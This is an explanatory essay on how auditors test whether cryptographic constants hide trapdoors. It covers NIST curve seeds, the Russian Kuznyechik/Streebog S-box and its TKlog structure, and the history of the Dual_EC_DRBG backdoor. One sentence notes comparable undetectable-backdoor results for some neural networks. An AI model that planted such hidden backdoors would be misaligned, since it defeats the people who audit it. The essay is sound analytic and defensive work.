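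Only about one hash in several hundred leads to a usable curve, so Solinas probably added a counter to his sentence and increased it until one worked. Anyone who found the sentence could check whether he stopped at the first usable curve. He would still have had some choice in the wording and the counter's format, though far less than among 2^160 possible seeds. Valsorda accepts that the sentence would not be a complete guarantee.

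### How much freedom a weakness needs

Suppose that one candidate in 2^20, or about a million, has a weakness that only the designer knows about. A designer with 20 bits of freedom can choose among 2^20 candidates and should expect one of them to be weak. More generally, as *Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016) explains, if a fraction ε of all candidates is weak and the designer can choose among N of them, the chance of finding at least one weak candidate is

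1 − (1 − ε)^N,

which is close to Nε when Nε is small. In the example, the chance is 63%. Two more bits of freedom raise it to 98%, while a designer with only ten bits has a chance of about 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the candidates are independent, which closely related ones, such as the possible AES tables, are not.

Bernstein and colleagues set out to measure N for several ways of justifying a curve. They wrote their study as mock advice to a saboteur who controls a standard. They used a harmless marker in place of a real weakness, the hexadecimal digits BADA55 in one of the curve's constants.

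When a curve is generated from a hashed seed, a saboteur can try as many seeds as their computing power allows. A search on 41 graphics cards took seven hours to find a seed for a 256-bit curve whose coefficient b begins with BADA55EC, as one value in 2^32 does. The curve passed all the usual public security tests, and anyone could confirm that b came from the seed.

To prevent this, Brainpool, a German consortium, replaced the seed with digits of π and e when it built its 2005 curves, but a designer still has to decide how to turn the digits into a curve. Bernstein and colleagues considered 17 constants and their reciprocals, about three ways of extracting the digits, 10 hash functions, nine ways of including a counter, six input lengths, two byte orders and eight ways of deriving the curve's two coefficients. Together, these choices give roughly 2^20 procedures. The marker has a chance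 of about 1 in 2^17 of appearing somewhere in the constant a procedure generates, so several of the procedures produced it. One of them starts from the cosine of 1 and looks, if anything, more natural than Brainpool's. In the researchers' experience, people who see only a finished procedure find it very hard to imagine how many others were possible.

Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's published procedure and got different curves from Brainpool's, except at the largest size, 512 bits. A slightly different procedure, published a few years later, does produce Brainpool's curves. The two procedures differ in what they do when a candidate for one coefficient fails a particular test. Nothing suggests sabotage, but Bernstein and colleagues found no mention of the mismatch in Brainpool's documents, and they wonder whether anyone had ever tried to verify the curves.

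Other designers avoid hashing. Some take the smallest constants that meet stated requirements, as researchers at Microsoft did, but they still must choose the requirements. Others choose the fastest secure curve. The table shows how a saboteur would fare under each approach if one curve in 2^20 were secretly weak and the curves were independent.

| Justification for the curve | Curves within reach | Chance of a weak one |
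|---|---|---|
| Hash of an unexplained seed | As many as the designer can compute | Close to 100% |
| Hash of a familiar number | About 2^20 | 63% |
| Smallest suitable constants | 294,912 | 25% |
| Fastest secure curve | Fewer than 960 | Under 0.1% |

These counts depend on a judgement about what the public would accept, which nobody has tested systematically. Bernstein also has a stake in the result, because he designed Curve25519, the curve that does best when speed decides. But the study deliberately overestimates the saboteur's options in that case, and the gap between 960 and 2^20 is too wide for a few doubtful entries to explain. Bernstein and colleagues know of no proposal that leaves exactly one curve. Valsorda thinks the effort to remove choice is overrated, since reasonable people disagree about what is best and can argue for many different designs.

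He doesn't believe that the NIST curves are weak either, and relies on an argument by Koblitz and Menezes that uses the same arithmetic in reverse. A designer who tries seeds can find a weak curve only if weak curves are fairly common. Suppose that the NSA could test 2^40 curves in 1997. For a good chance of success, it would have needed a weakness that affects about one curve in 2^40. For the 256-bit curve, that means about 2^216 weak values of b, yet no outsider has recognised such a weakness in more than 25 years of study. Anyone who discovered it could also use it, which would make it an unattractive trapdoor for an agency whose own government relies on these curves. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, since differential attacks also stayed secret for well over a decade.

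## Testing a table against its claimed random origin: the Russian S-box

When designers say they found a table by random search but have lost the program, an auditor can't rerun the search but can still test the claim. Random permutations are statistically very similar, so a table that differs sharply from them probably has another origin. The best-documented audit of this kind concerns the S-box used in both Russia's hash function Streebog and its block cipher Kuznyechik.

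### What the designers said

In 2018 the standards body ISO was considering Kuznyechik for its list of international block ciphers, and some national delegations asked where the S-box had come from. The proposal's editors replied with *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box* (Shishkin and Marshalko, 2018), which says that the designers made the table for Streebog in 2007 by a pseudorandom search and that "No secret structure was enforced".

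Shishkin and Marshalko list five criteria, all of which an auditor can check from the table:

- The differential uniformity is 8.
- The linearity is 56. (The memo gives this score and the previous one as fractions, apparently with the denominators swapped.)
- The algebraic degree is 7, the highest possible for an 8-bit permutation. This means that a formula for any output bit, or any XOR of output bits, has to multiply seven input bits together somewhere.
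- The table satisfies as few simple equations as possible.
- No input maps to itself.

The table satisfies no quadratic equations, which attacks like the one Courtois and Pieprzyk proposed against AES need as a starting point. It satisfies 441 independent cubic equations, the minimum for any table of this size. An equation of degree three or less in eight input bits and eight output bits has 697 possible terms. The table's 256 entries impose at most 256 conditions on the coefficients, which leaves at least 697 − 256 = 441 independent equations.

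So the table meets all the criteria, but many procedures could have produced one that does. The designers have given more detailed but differing accounts of their search elsewhere. In *Reverse-Engineering the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznyechik and STRIBOBr1*, Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko (2016) quote an account of a conversation at a Moscow workshop in 2014, in which members of the design team recalled randomising "various building blocks" until they had a good enough table. According to the slides *ISO Update* (Perrin, 2020), the designers said privately at ISO that they had used a Fisher–Yates shuffle, a standard procedure that gives every permutation the same chance. The second account is much easier to test, because building blocks could leave a structure in the table but a shuffle would not.

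### Measuring the distance from random

Bonnetain and colleagues measure how unusual a table is with a score called an anomaly. The auditor chooses a property and estimates what fraction of all 8-bit permutations show it at least as strongly as the table does. The anomaly is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction. An anomaly of 10 means that about one in 2^10, or 1,024, random permutations shows the property at least as strongly as the table.

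Take the counts behind the differential uniformity. There are 65,025 of them, one for each pair of non-zero input and output patterns. In a random permutation, the chance that a given count equals d, which is always even, is close to

e^(−1/2) / (2^(d/2) × (d/2)!).

For d = 8 this is about 0.0016, so a random table should have about 103 counts of 8, along with about 11 higher counts. The Russian S-box has only 25 counts of 8 and none higher. If the counts are independent, the chance of having none higher is about 2^-16 and the chance of having so few counts of 8 is about 2^-64.5. Together they give an anomaly of 80.6.

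The designers' criteria explain only a small part of this. Finding a random table with a differential uniformity of at most 8 takes about 2^16 draws, which is easy, but such a table will still have about 100 counts of 8. Finding one with only 25 would take roughly 2^80 draws, which was far out of reach in 2007 and still is. Biryukov and colleagues, who first made this calculation, concluded that the designers had neither drawn the table at random nor kept the best of many random draws.

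Perrin lists anomalies for several ciphers and three properties. The third concerns boomerang attacks, which join two short differential predictions to cover more rounds.

| S-box | Origin | Differential | Linear | Boomerang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Published rule | 7,382.1 | 3,329.4 | 9,000.1 |
| Kalyna (first of four) | Hill climbing | 104.2 | 235.8 | 29.7 |
| Kuznyechik and Streebog | Random search, according to the designers | 80.6 | 34.4 | 14.2 |
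| Skipjack | Unexplained | 0.2 | 54.4 | 1.0 |
| MD2, an early hash function | Random | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The AES scores can't be literal odds. There are only 2^1684 permutations, so no property can have a true anomaly above 1,684. The formula assumes the counts are independent, and that assumption fails badly for a table as regular as the AES one.

A high anomaly in this table means an S-box resists an attack unusually well. The AES S-box is much further from random than the Russian one, but its rule is public, so this is no reason to suspect a trapdoor. Kalyna's S-box also scores above the Russian one on all three properties, as we would expect after hill climbing. The anomaly measures how far an S-box is from random, not whether its designers meant harm. It counts against the Russian designers only because they said their S-box was random.

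The method is useful even when the designers have claimed nothing, as with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA designed in secret. Its S-box looks ordinary on two of the properties, but only about one random table in 2^54 resists linear attacks as well as it does, so someone evidently selected for that resistance. As with DES, the undisclosed criterion made the cipher stronger, at least against the attack in question.

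### Properties chosen after seeing the table

The auditor must not tailor the property to the table. In an extreme example from Perrin, the property is the number of inputs on which a permutation agrees with the table under test. Only the table itself scores 256, so its anomaly is 1,684. But every permutation, including one produced by a random shuffle, gets the same anomaly when it is tested this way against itself.

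Differential uniformity doesn't have this problem, because cryptographers were using it long before anyone designed Streebog. A structure that someone discovers by studying a table is more doubtful. Analysts who try enough formulas may find one that fits by luck, or because it has enough adjustable constants to fit any table. This objection matters for the Russian S-box, whose structure analysts did find by studying the table.

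### Three ways to compute the same table

Biryukov and colleagues first calculated how far each choice of input and output bits departs from chance, and drew the results as a grid with one coloured pixel for each choice. The grid showed faint vertical lines whose positions were closed under XOR, so the team could use a linear map to bring the lines together. After this rearrangement, one corner of the grid contained a 16-by-16 block that was almost entirely zeros.

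From this they worked out a procedure that reproduces the S-box. It applies a linear map, splits the byte into two 4-bit halves, changes each half depending on the other, and applies another linear map. In hardware, this took up 2.5 times less space than before and had an eighth of the delay. It was odd that the designers had never published an efficient way to compute the S-box, because Shishkin had said in 2013 that they wanted one that needed few operations.

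But the procedure was clumsy, and one of its 4-bit parts was so weak that a certain input difference always produced the same output difference. It didn't look like something anyone would choose. In 2017 Perrin and Udovenko published another procedure, based on logarithms in a finite field, which they found while studying the S-box of the Belarusian cipher BelT. This second procedure ended in arithmetic they couldn't simplify. They guessed that both procedures were side effects of a simpler one.

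Perrin published the simpler one in 2019. He called it TKlog, after TK-26, the Russian committee behind the standards.

### What TKlog does

TKlog works in a field of 256 elements, as the AES rule does, but with the polynomial x^8 + x^4 + x^3 + x^2 + 1. Let α be the element 02. Every non-zero input equals α^k for exactly one k from 0 to 254, and this k is the input's logarithm. Dividing k by 17 gives a quotient j from 0 to 14 and a remainder i from 0 to 16.

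The inputs with remainder 0, together with the input 00, form a smaller field F of 16 elements inside the large one. The other non-zero inputs fall into 16 groups of 15, one for each remainder from 1 to 16, and each group consists of the non-zero elements of F multiplied by a constant.

The 256 possible outputs divide instead into 16 shifted copies of F, each made by XORing every element of F with a constant. The S-box sends each of the 16 groups into a different copy, filling 15 of its 16 places. It sends the 16 elements of F to the remaining places, one in each copy.

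For inputs outside F, the formula is

S(α^(i + 17j)) = κ(16 − i) ⊕ (α^17)^s(j),

where κ is an affine map from 4 bits to 8, and s is a fixed shuffle of the numbers from 0 to 14. The remainder i decides which copy of F the output lies in, and the quotient j decides the position relative to κ(16 − i).

Two entries show how it works. The input 02 is α^1, so i = 1 and j = 0. Since κ(15) is DC in hexadecimal and s(0) is 0, the output is DC ⊕ 01 = DD, or 221 in decimal. The input 2D (45 in decimal) is α^18, so i = 1 and j = 1. Since s(1) is 12 and (α^17)^12 is DD, the output is DC ⊕ DD = 01. Both outputs match the published table.

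Because i and j act separately, the S-box has a regularity that anyone can check. Doubling an input in this field usually raises i by 1 and leaves j alone, so only the κ part of the output changes. For 120 of the 256 inputs, the change is the same:

S(2x) ⊕ S(x) = 12 in hexadecimal.

In a random table, any particular pattern would appear for about one input. None of the designers' five criteria would detect this, because the differential property compares inputs related by XOR, not by multiplication.

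TKlog also explains the earlier discoveries. Perrin proved that every TKlog has a structure like the one found in 2016, and that the picture of its linear biases always shows the same kind of lines. The lines remain even if someone disguises the table by applying affine maps before and after it, so an auditor could use them to recognise another TKlog.

### How unlikely is the structure?

There are 16 possible polynomials for an 8-bit TKlog, about 2^30.3 linear parts for κ, 2^8 added constants and 15! shuffles, which together give about 2^82.6 tables. There are about 2^1684 permutations on 8 bits, so the chance that a random one is a TKlog is about 2^-1601. In *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

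The exact figure deserves some caution because Perrin defined the TKlog family after working out the Russian table's structure, and he could have made the family larger or smaller. But TKlog is much less tailored to the table than the agreement score, whose definition includes all 256 entries. Specifying one table within TKlog takes fewer than 83 bits, while specifying any permutation of 256 values takes about 1,684.

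Bonnetain and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on TKlog, or on any other particular structure. It uses only the length of a program that computes the table. A program in the language C does this in 165 characters of 7 bits each, or 1,155 bits. There are fewer than 2^1156 strings of that length or shorter, and each one computes at most one table, if it is a valid program at all. So the fraction of tables with such a short program is at most

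2^1156 / 2^1684 = 2^-528.

This bound already allows for every formula that analysts might have tried. Perrin lowers it to 2^-1059 in *Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2019), using a 78-byte (624-bit) program in the machine code of ordinary PCs.

Like a high anomaly, a short program isn't evidence of malice, since a short program can also compute the AES S-box. But a random shuffle would almost never produce a table that a program this short can compute.

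### The designers' replies

The designers' replies come partly from the memo and partly from Perrin's slides, where he summarises his opponents' position and is plainly impatient with them.

Shishkin and Marshalko pointed out that any table has many representations, and gave the AES S-box as an example. That is true, but almost all tables have only long representations. Shishkin and Marshalko wrote before Perrin published TKlog, and they praised the 2016 result as a scientific breakthrough that would help people implement the cipher. After he published it, the designers maintained that the structure was a coincidence.

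At ISO, the designers also listed the structures that others had used for 8-bit S-boxes. They counted about 2^1488 tables with these structures and described that number as approaching the total. Perrin replied that the total is 2^196 times larger. By the designers' own count, then, a random table would have one of these structures with probability about 2^-196.

They also argued that structure appears by itself when a designer optimises the differential and linear properties. Perrin calls this simply untrue, and the short-program bound supports him. If a designer searches through N random tables, the probability that any of them is this simple is at most N × 2^-528, whatever criteria the designer uses to choose among them. For 2^100 tables, the probability is at most 2^-428.

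Another reply was that the short program is evidence about C rather than about the S-box. But C dates from the 1970s, so it wasn't designed with this table in mind, and the program is even shorter in machine code. The objection would be good if someone had invented a language with the Russian table as a built-in command.

The most charitable reading is that the designers did choose at random, but from among TKlogs, which would make the memo's word "pseudorandom" technically true. Perrin generated a million random TKlogs. None had a lower differential uniformity or linearity than the Russian S-box, which otherwise looked typical of the TKlogs that equalled it. We would expect this if the designers had drawn TKlogs until they found one with good scores.

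Perrin rejects this defence with an analogy. Suppose a friend promises five random numbers between 0 and 1,000,000, returns with 5, 2, 4, 5 and 3, and explains that they rolled a die. The numbers are random and within the range, but the friend's original description was close to meaningless. The defence also fits badly with the Fisher–Yates shuffle and with the statement that nobody enforced a secret structure.

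The origin claim, as the designers stated it, is therefore false for all practical purposes, but this doesn't explain why they made it. In October 2019, Perrin met the alleged designer of the S-box in Paris, who still insisted that the table was random. Perrin writes that he doesn't know whether there is a backdoor, and that someone else may have tampered with the generation process.

After researchers showed that different round constants could have made Streebog insecure, the same designers published a note explaining how they had derived theirs. According to Biryukov and colleagues, the seeds for these constants were Russian names written backwards. No comparable explanation exists for the S-box.

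### Can anyone exploit it?

In a 2019 message to an internet standards group, *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*, Perrin reported that he had no attack but urged caution. This was partly because Arnaud Bannier had proved that a certain kind of trapdoor cipher needs an S-box that maps shifted copies of one set to shifted copies of another. The Russian S-box maps multiplied copies of one set to shifted copies of another, so Bannier's construction doesn't apply directly.

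Perrin is more worried about Streebog than about Kuznyechik. Streebog's designers specified the step that mixes bytes as a 64-by-64 matrix of bits. That matrix can be rewritten as an 8-by-8 matrix over a field defined by the same polynomial as TKlog's, so the mixing step and the S-box interact with the same subsets.

In *On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik*, Fomin considers attacks that rely on a set of message blocks that one or more rounds of the cipher map back to itself. He requires the set to contain every combination formed by choosing each of the block's 16 bytes from its own subset of byte values. He proves that each subset must then be a shifted copy of an XOR-closed set, and that the S-box must map it to another such copy.

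A computer search found every such pair of subsets for the Russian S-box: two of size 16, 1,943 of size 4 and 2,730 of size 2. In each case, the mixing step destroys the pattern. This proves that the attack is impossible, which is a stronger result than a failed attempt. But the proof covers only one class of attack, and it doesn't cover Streebog.

Stănică, Dutta and Mandal (2026), in *Extended c-differential distinguishers of full 9 and reduced-round Kuznyechik cipher*, compare the encryption of a message x with that of cx ⊕ a, where c is a constant. They are looking for the kind of multiplicative regularity that TKlog creates, although they multiply in the field that Kuznyechik's mixing step uses. For two values of c, one output pattern appears for 64 of the S-box's 256 inputs, compared with at most 8 for an ordinary differential.

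Kuznyechik XORs a secret key into the message before the first S-boxes, which hinders the attacker because multiplying by c doesn't commute with that step. Stănică and colleagues therefore analyse a modified cipher without it. In that cipher, the probability of the best two-round prediction they found rises from 2^-89.2 to 2^-84.0, but the advantage disappears by four rounds.

They also report a statistical bias after all nine rounds of the modified cipher, but the evidence for it is weak. In each run of five million trials, they tracked 65,280 combinations of input and output difference, each of which should have occurred about 77 times. The strongest result was a combination that occurred 1.7 times as often as expected. Chance alone would produce a peak that large in roughly one run in 500. They tested 35 configurations with two random seeds and up to nine rounds, or up to 630 runs, so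 one such peak would not be surprising. They found individually significant combinations at eight and nine rounds but none at five, six or seven, although a real bias should weaken with every round. Even if the bias is real, it only distinguishes the modified cipher from a random permutation and doesn't recover a key.

### What the standards bodies did

ISO adopted Streebog in October 2018, a few weeks after the memo. In early 2019, after TKlog became public, it postponed its decision on Kuznyechik. That July, Perrin told an internet standards meeting that both algorithms should be deprecated. In January 2020 he described their standing at ISO as "Good" for Streebog and "Bad" for Kuznyechik, although they use the same S-box. In Russia, a law of April 2019 made national algorithms mandatory.

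The designers' supporters complained that no other country would face such treatment. Perrin replied that the United States had made the same complaint less than a year earlier. They also told him that in the real world nobody retires an algorithm unless someone has found an attack on it. He answered that he had never claimed to have an attack, but he objected to lying.

A false statement about an S-box doesn't make a cipher breakable, but outside analysts depend on designers to tell them where to look. Because nobody told them about the TKlog structure, they lost years in which they could have analyzed it. The designer of STRIBOB, an unrelated algorithm that had borrowed the Russian S-box, replaced that S-box with a documented one, partly because of the secrecy.

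### What "no attack found" is worth

Anyone who relies on the Russian S-box today is relying on the absence of a published attack that exploits its structure. The recent history of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, shows the limits of that kind of evidence. HAWK's designers entered it in a NIST competition for schemes that could withstand quantum computers, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

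For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to double in size to regain the intended security, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK.

The flaw was a symmetry, rather than a trapdoor, in the lattice that HAWK uses, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The designers had published everything needed to find it. Earlier work had proved that an efficient way to find such a symmetry would lead to an attack, but had left open whether one existed. One of the model's agents dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work. Analysts of the Russian S-box are in a similar position. They know of a striking regularity and of attacks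 that use related ones, but nobody has yet connected this regularity to those attacks.

How much a failed search should reassure us depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose reviewers would find a weakness, if there was one, with probability q. Their failure then multiplies the odds that a weakness exists by 1 − q. If q is 0.9, the odds fall by 90%, but if q is 0.2, they fall by only 20%. We can't estimate q for two years of expert review from HAWK alone, but that case suggests q can be lower than people assume.

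An auditor who reports that nobody has found an attack should therefore report who searched, with what tools and for how long. A search that was thorough in 2019 may not be now that models can do this work. For a planted weakness, q is probably lower than for an accidental one, because the designer can test the weakness against every published attack before releasing the table.

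## Asking who may hold a secret about a constant: Dual_EC_DRBG

An auditor who searches an S-box for hidden structure may find it, because the structure is in the table. Perrin found the Russian formula that way. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST recommended from 2006 to 2013, poses a different problem. It uses two published constants, P and Q, which are related by a number, and anyone who knows that number can predict the generator's output. The number always exists, so the auditor has to ask whether anyone knows it, and the constants look the same either way.

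### How the generator works

P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, usually one of the NIST curves. A point is a solution (x, y) of the curve's equation, and there is a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of P gives the multiple sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even if s is 256 bits long, but nobody has published a practical way to recover s from P and sP.

The generator keeps a secret number s as its internal state. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who co-wrote the standard, gives a simplified description in his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*. In it, the generator computes sQ, turns it into an integer and outputs most of the bits. It then computes sP, and the result becomes the next s. Someone who sees the output knows most of sQ but can't work out s from it.

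The weakness comes from using the same s twice. The output depends on sQ and the next state depends on sP, so an eavesdropper who knows the number relating P to Q can use the output to work out the next state. They can then predict later output, which may include secret keys. As far as anyone has shown, later output remains unpredictable to everyone else.

### Why P and Q can't settle the question

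The same thing happens with much smaller numbers. Take the powers of 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 17:

3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, 16, 14, 8, 7, 4, 12, 2, 6, 1.

The first 16 powers of 3 modulo 17 include every value from 1 to 16 exactly once. If somebody publishes 3 together with any value in that range, the second number is therefore a power of 3. For the pair 3 and 5, the power is 3^5, since 243 = 14 × 17 + 5.

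The existence of the exponent is no evidence of how the publisher chose 5. One publisher might pick a number from 1 to 16 at random. Another might pick an exponent from the same range at random and raise 3 to that power modulo 17. Each method produces 5 with probability 1/16, so the 5 doesn't favour either explanation. Only the second publisher knows the exponent from the start. The first could find it here in at most 16 attempts, but the curve in Dual_EC_DRBG has about 2^256 points, too many to try.

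Two Microsoft cryptographers made the corresponding point about the real generator in slides for an August 2007 conference (Shumow and Ferguson, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*). A NIST curve of this type has a prime number of points, so whatever Q is, some multiplier relates it to P. Every possible Q is equally likely whether the designer picks the multiplier at random or picks Q itself at random. Even an auditor who somehow computed the multiplier would not learn whether anyone else had known it.

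The checks from the earlier sections therefore don't help. An anomaly score can't expose a rigged Q, because it has exactly the same distribution as an honestly generated one. Counting the designer's choices doesn't help either. A saboteur who wants a weak elliptic curve may have to search through a million candidates, but every Q has a multiplier, so a saboteur who wants a rigged Q needs only one candidate. Years of failed cryptanalysis are also weak evidence that Q is safe, since reviewers have practically no chance of finding the multiplier even when somebody knows it.

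Once someone finds a structure in an S-box, anyone can try to use it. The general form of the Dual_EC_DRBG trapdoor has been public since 2007, but people still can't compute the secret number needed to use it. An auditor can discover that a design allows such a secret, as Shumow and Ferguson did from the specification, but not whether anyone holds it. Theorists have since obtained comparable results for some neural networks.

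### What a verifiable origin would have shown

The remaining check is how Q was chosen. A designer can hash a published seed, as for the NIST curves, and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q, hashing again if the curve has no point there. A designer who started from a known multiple of P could not find a seed that leads to it. The choice of P must be equally verifiable, because otherwise the designer could generate Q from a seed and then choose P as a known multiple of Q. In Dual_EC_DRBG, P is the curve's standard base point.

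Trying one seed after another, which undermines the method for the NIST curves, is hopeless here. Suppose a designer tries 2^60 seeds and has a list of 2^60 points whose relation to P they already know. The chance that any seed leads to a point on the list is about

2^60 × 2^60 / 2^256 = 2^-136.

So a hashed Q is nearly a proof that nobody knows the number, unless somebody can solve the underlying mathematical problem, which would also break most elliptic-curve cryptography. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, agrees that designers can choose the points in a way that proves they don't know a trapdoor. NIST had a procedure for this, but as far as Kelsey knows, nobody ever used it.

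Kelsey asked Don Johnson about the origin of Q on 27 October 2004, well before NIST adopted the generator. Johnson had presented it at a NIST workshop that July. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reprints his reply, in which he wrote that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". That private key is the number that opens the trapdoor. If Johnson was right, whoever made Q had that number at the time, however honest they were. They may have deleted it afterwards, but nobody can prove that they did.

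Johnson added that the designers could have generated Q the same way as a standard base point, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

### How the generator entered three standards

The generator reached the public through three standards bodies. X9, an American committee for banking standards, started work on random number generation in 1998 and added the NSA's generator to its draft in 2003. ISO was then well advanced with its own standard, which didn't include the generator, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved the draft. The American delegation objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement, which contained the same P and Q. ISO published a standard that included the generator in 2005. NIST published its standard in June 2006, with the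 generator as one of four options.

By then Kristian Gjøsteen, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, had told NIST in March 2006 that the output was measurably biased, which is a basic failing in a random number generator. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko strengthened the result in May. NIST could have removed the bias by discarding more bits from each output. That would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use, though the public didn't yet know there might be one. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who later reviewed the episode for NIST, found that the NSA had called the fix unnecessary and that NIST had accepted this. His assessment is in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology.

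The other objection was the trapdoor itself. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian company Certicom, described it in a patent application in January 2005. They proposed it as a way for "trusted law enforcement agents" to recover keys, and explained how to prevent the trapdoor by hashing a seed to get Q. Niels Ferguson raised the problem with the X9 committee the same year, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

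Steve Lipner of Microsoft, another of NIST's reviewers, remarks that this may be literally true. But secure generation only keeps the number from outsiders, so it doesn't answer the objection that the NSA itself had it. A public seed would have been just as secure and would have addressed everyone's concern.

Kelsey recalls that the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat" to the committee. The obvious solution was to replace the NSA's points with verifiably generated ones. But at least one vendor had already built the NSA's points into a product, so the committee kept them in the standard and let implementers generate their own. NIST advised against generating new points, and its certification rules required the NSA's.

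### The public warning and the reports of 2013

Shumow and Ferguson made the problem widely known in August 2007. They didn't know the number for the real Q, so they made a new Q whose number they knew and tested the generator with that. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the internal state. They wrote that they were not accusing NIST of planting a trapdoor, and that they didn't know how Q was chosen or whether its designer knew the number.

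That November, Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard. The reply may have been accurate, but it wasn't reassuring, because examining P and Q could not have revealed such evidence and NIST had not publicly established where they came from.

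Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use the generator after this, since it was suspect and thousands of times slower than the alternatives. But more than 50 certified cryptographic modules included it, although NIST points out that this doesn't mean products widely used it. RSA Security, a large American vendor, had made it the default in BSAFE, a library that other companies build into their software.

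On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published reports based on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. The *Times* reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator. It also said it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". According to FCW's *NIST reopens NSA-altered standards* (2013), this statement did not deny that weaknesses exist.

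RSA then warned developers against its own default, as the cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in BSAFE. RSA denied making a secret contract to use a generator that it knew was flawed. That denial could be true even if RSA took the money, as long as it didn't know of the flaw when it agreed to the deal.

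NIST removed the generator from its draft guidance on 21 April 2014, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (NIST, 2014). The final version, without the generator, appeared on 24 June 2015, according to *Dual EC DRBG*, Project Bullrun's site that collects research on the case. NIST never established that anyone held the number, but the fact that nobody could rule it out was enough reason to remove the generator from a standard.

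### What is documented and what is inferred

Much of the evidence concerns the NSA's conduct. Felten quotes a leaked description of an NSA programme that aimed, among other things, to "influence policies, standards, and specification" for commercial encryption, but the passages he quotes don't mention Dual_EC_DRBG. A separate leaked memo contains the sentence "Eventually, NSA became the sole editor", which many people took to be about NIST. iTnews' *Leaked NSA docs suggest Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor* prints a longer extract, in which the NSA became sole editor in the ISO process after some manoeuvring with the Canadian delegation.

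| Claim | Standing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA supplied the generator, P and Q | Documented | Kelsey's slides |
| The NSA opposed a verifiable way of making Q | Documented, but only by one email | Johnson's reply to Kelsey |
| The NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption | Documented | Leaked description of the programme |
| The NSA paid RSA to make the generator its default | Reported by journalists | Reuters |
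| The NSA knows the number relating P and Q | Inferred | All of the above, and the *Times* account of the memos |
| The NSA has used the number to read messages | Not publicly established | None that identifies a case |

Two later events also look suspicious. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a March 2007 revision added a step that made the trapdoor work where it had previously failed. The official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the internal state, but a simpler change would have done that better. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal for web encryption that would have exposed more of a generator's output, which is what an attacker needs to use the trapdoor. The stated justification was "cryptographic parity", an undefined term that cryptographers don't commonly use. Neither event proves anything by itself, since people can add unnecessary features for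 innocent reasons.

NSA officials have given a more ordinary explanation. Asecuritysite's *Dual EC* quotes Michael Wertheimer, then the agency's director of research, as writing that the points stayed in the standard because the NSA was already using them to protect Defense Department users. Richard George, a former technical director on the agency's defensive side, recalled telling the people writing the standard that nobody else would use such an ugly, slow generator.

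Bart Preneel, who reviewed the case for NIST alongside Felten and Lipner, calls the argument about existing users very weak. Two devices can exchange encrypted messages even if they generate random numbers differently, so NIST could have recommended a new Q without breaking anything already in use. George's account is also hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA, since an agency has little reason to pay to make a generator a default if it expects nobody else to use it.

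NIST's reviewers heard the same briefings but drew different conclusions. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, while Lipner saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately undermined the generator. Preneel had no doubt that including it was a serious mistake but felt he had too little information to say whether NIST was complicit. The reviewers had seen few of the original documents. The case against the NSA still seems strong, because it had the opportunity and a motive, and it turned down an easy procedure that would have cleared it.

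### How NIST reviewed its own process

NIST's staff admitted to the reviewers that they had asked whether they thought Dual_EC_DRBG had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether a standard should include an algorithm that could have one. An auditor can answer the second question from the specification alone, whereas the answer to the first depends on how far the auditor trusts the designer. By 2005, the answer to the second question was available to everyone on the committee.

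Kelsey gives four reasons for the failure: NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves, the small group of editors discounted outside criticism, the generator had a champion on the committee, and nobody kept good records of how the group dealt with objections. Felten reports that NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist on its staff at the time. In a draft section on the generator's security, Kelsey left his colleagues a note that began, "I'm really blowing smoke here", and asked for help from somebody who understood the attacks.

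The published standard also hid the generator's origin by naming two NIST employees as authors and listing the NSA's contributors only in the acknowledgements. NIST has since promised to list all co-authors, identify anything the NSA contributes and publicly answer every public comment. The advisory committee recommended that NIST hire more specialists and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. Kelsey thought the procedural changes were mostly not enough to prevent another such case, and put more hope in independent expertise and a different staff attitude.

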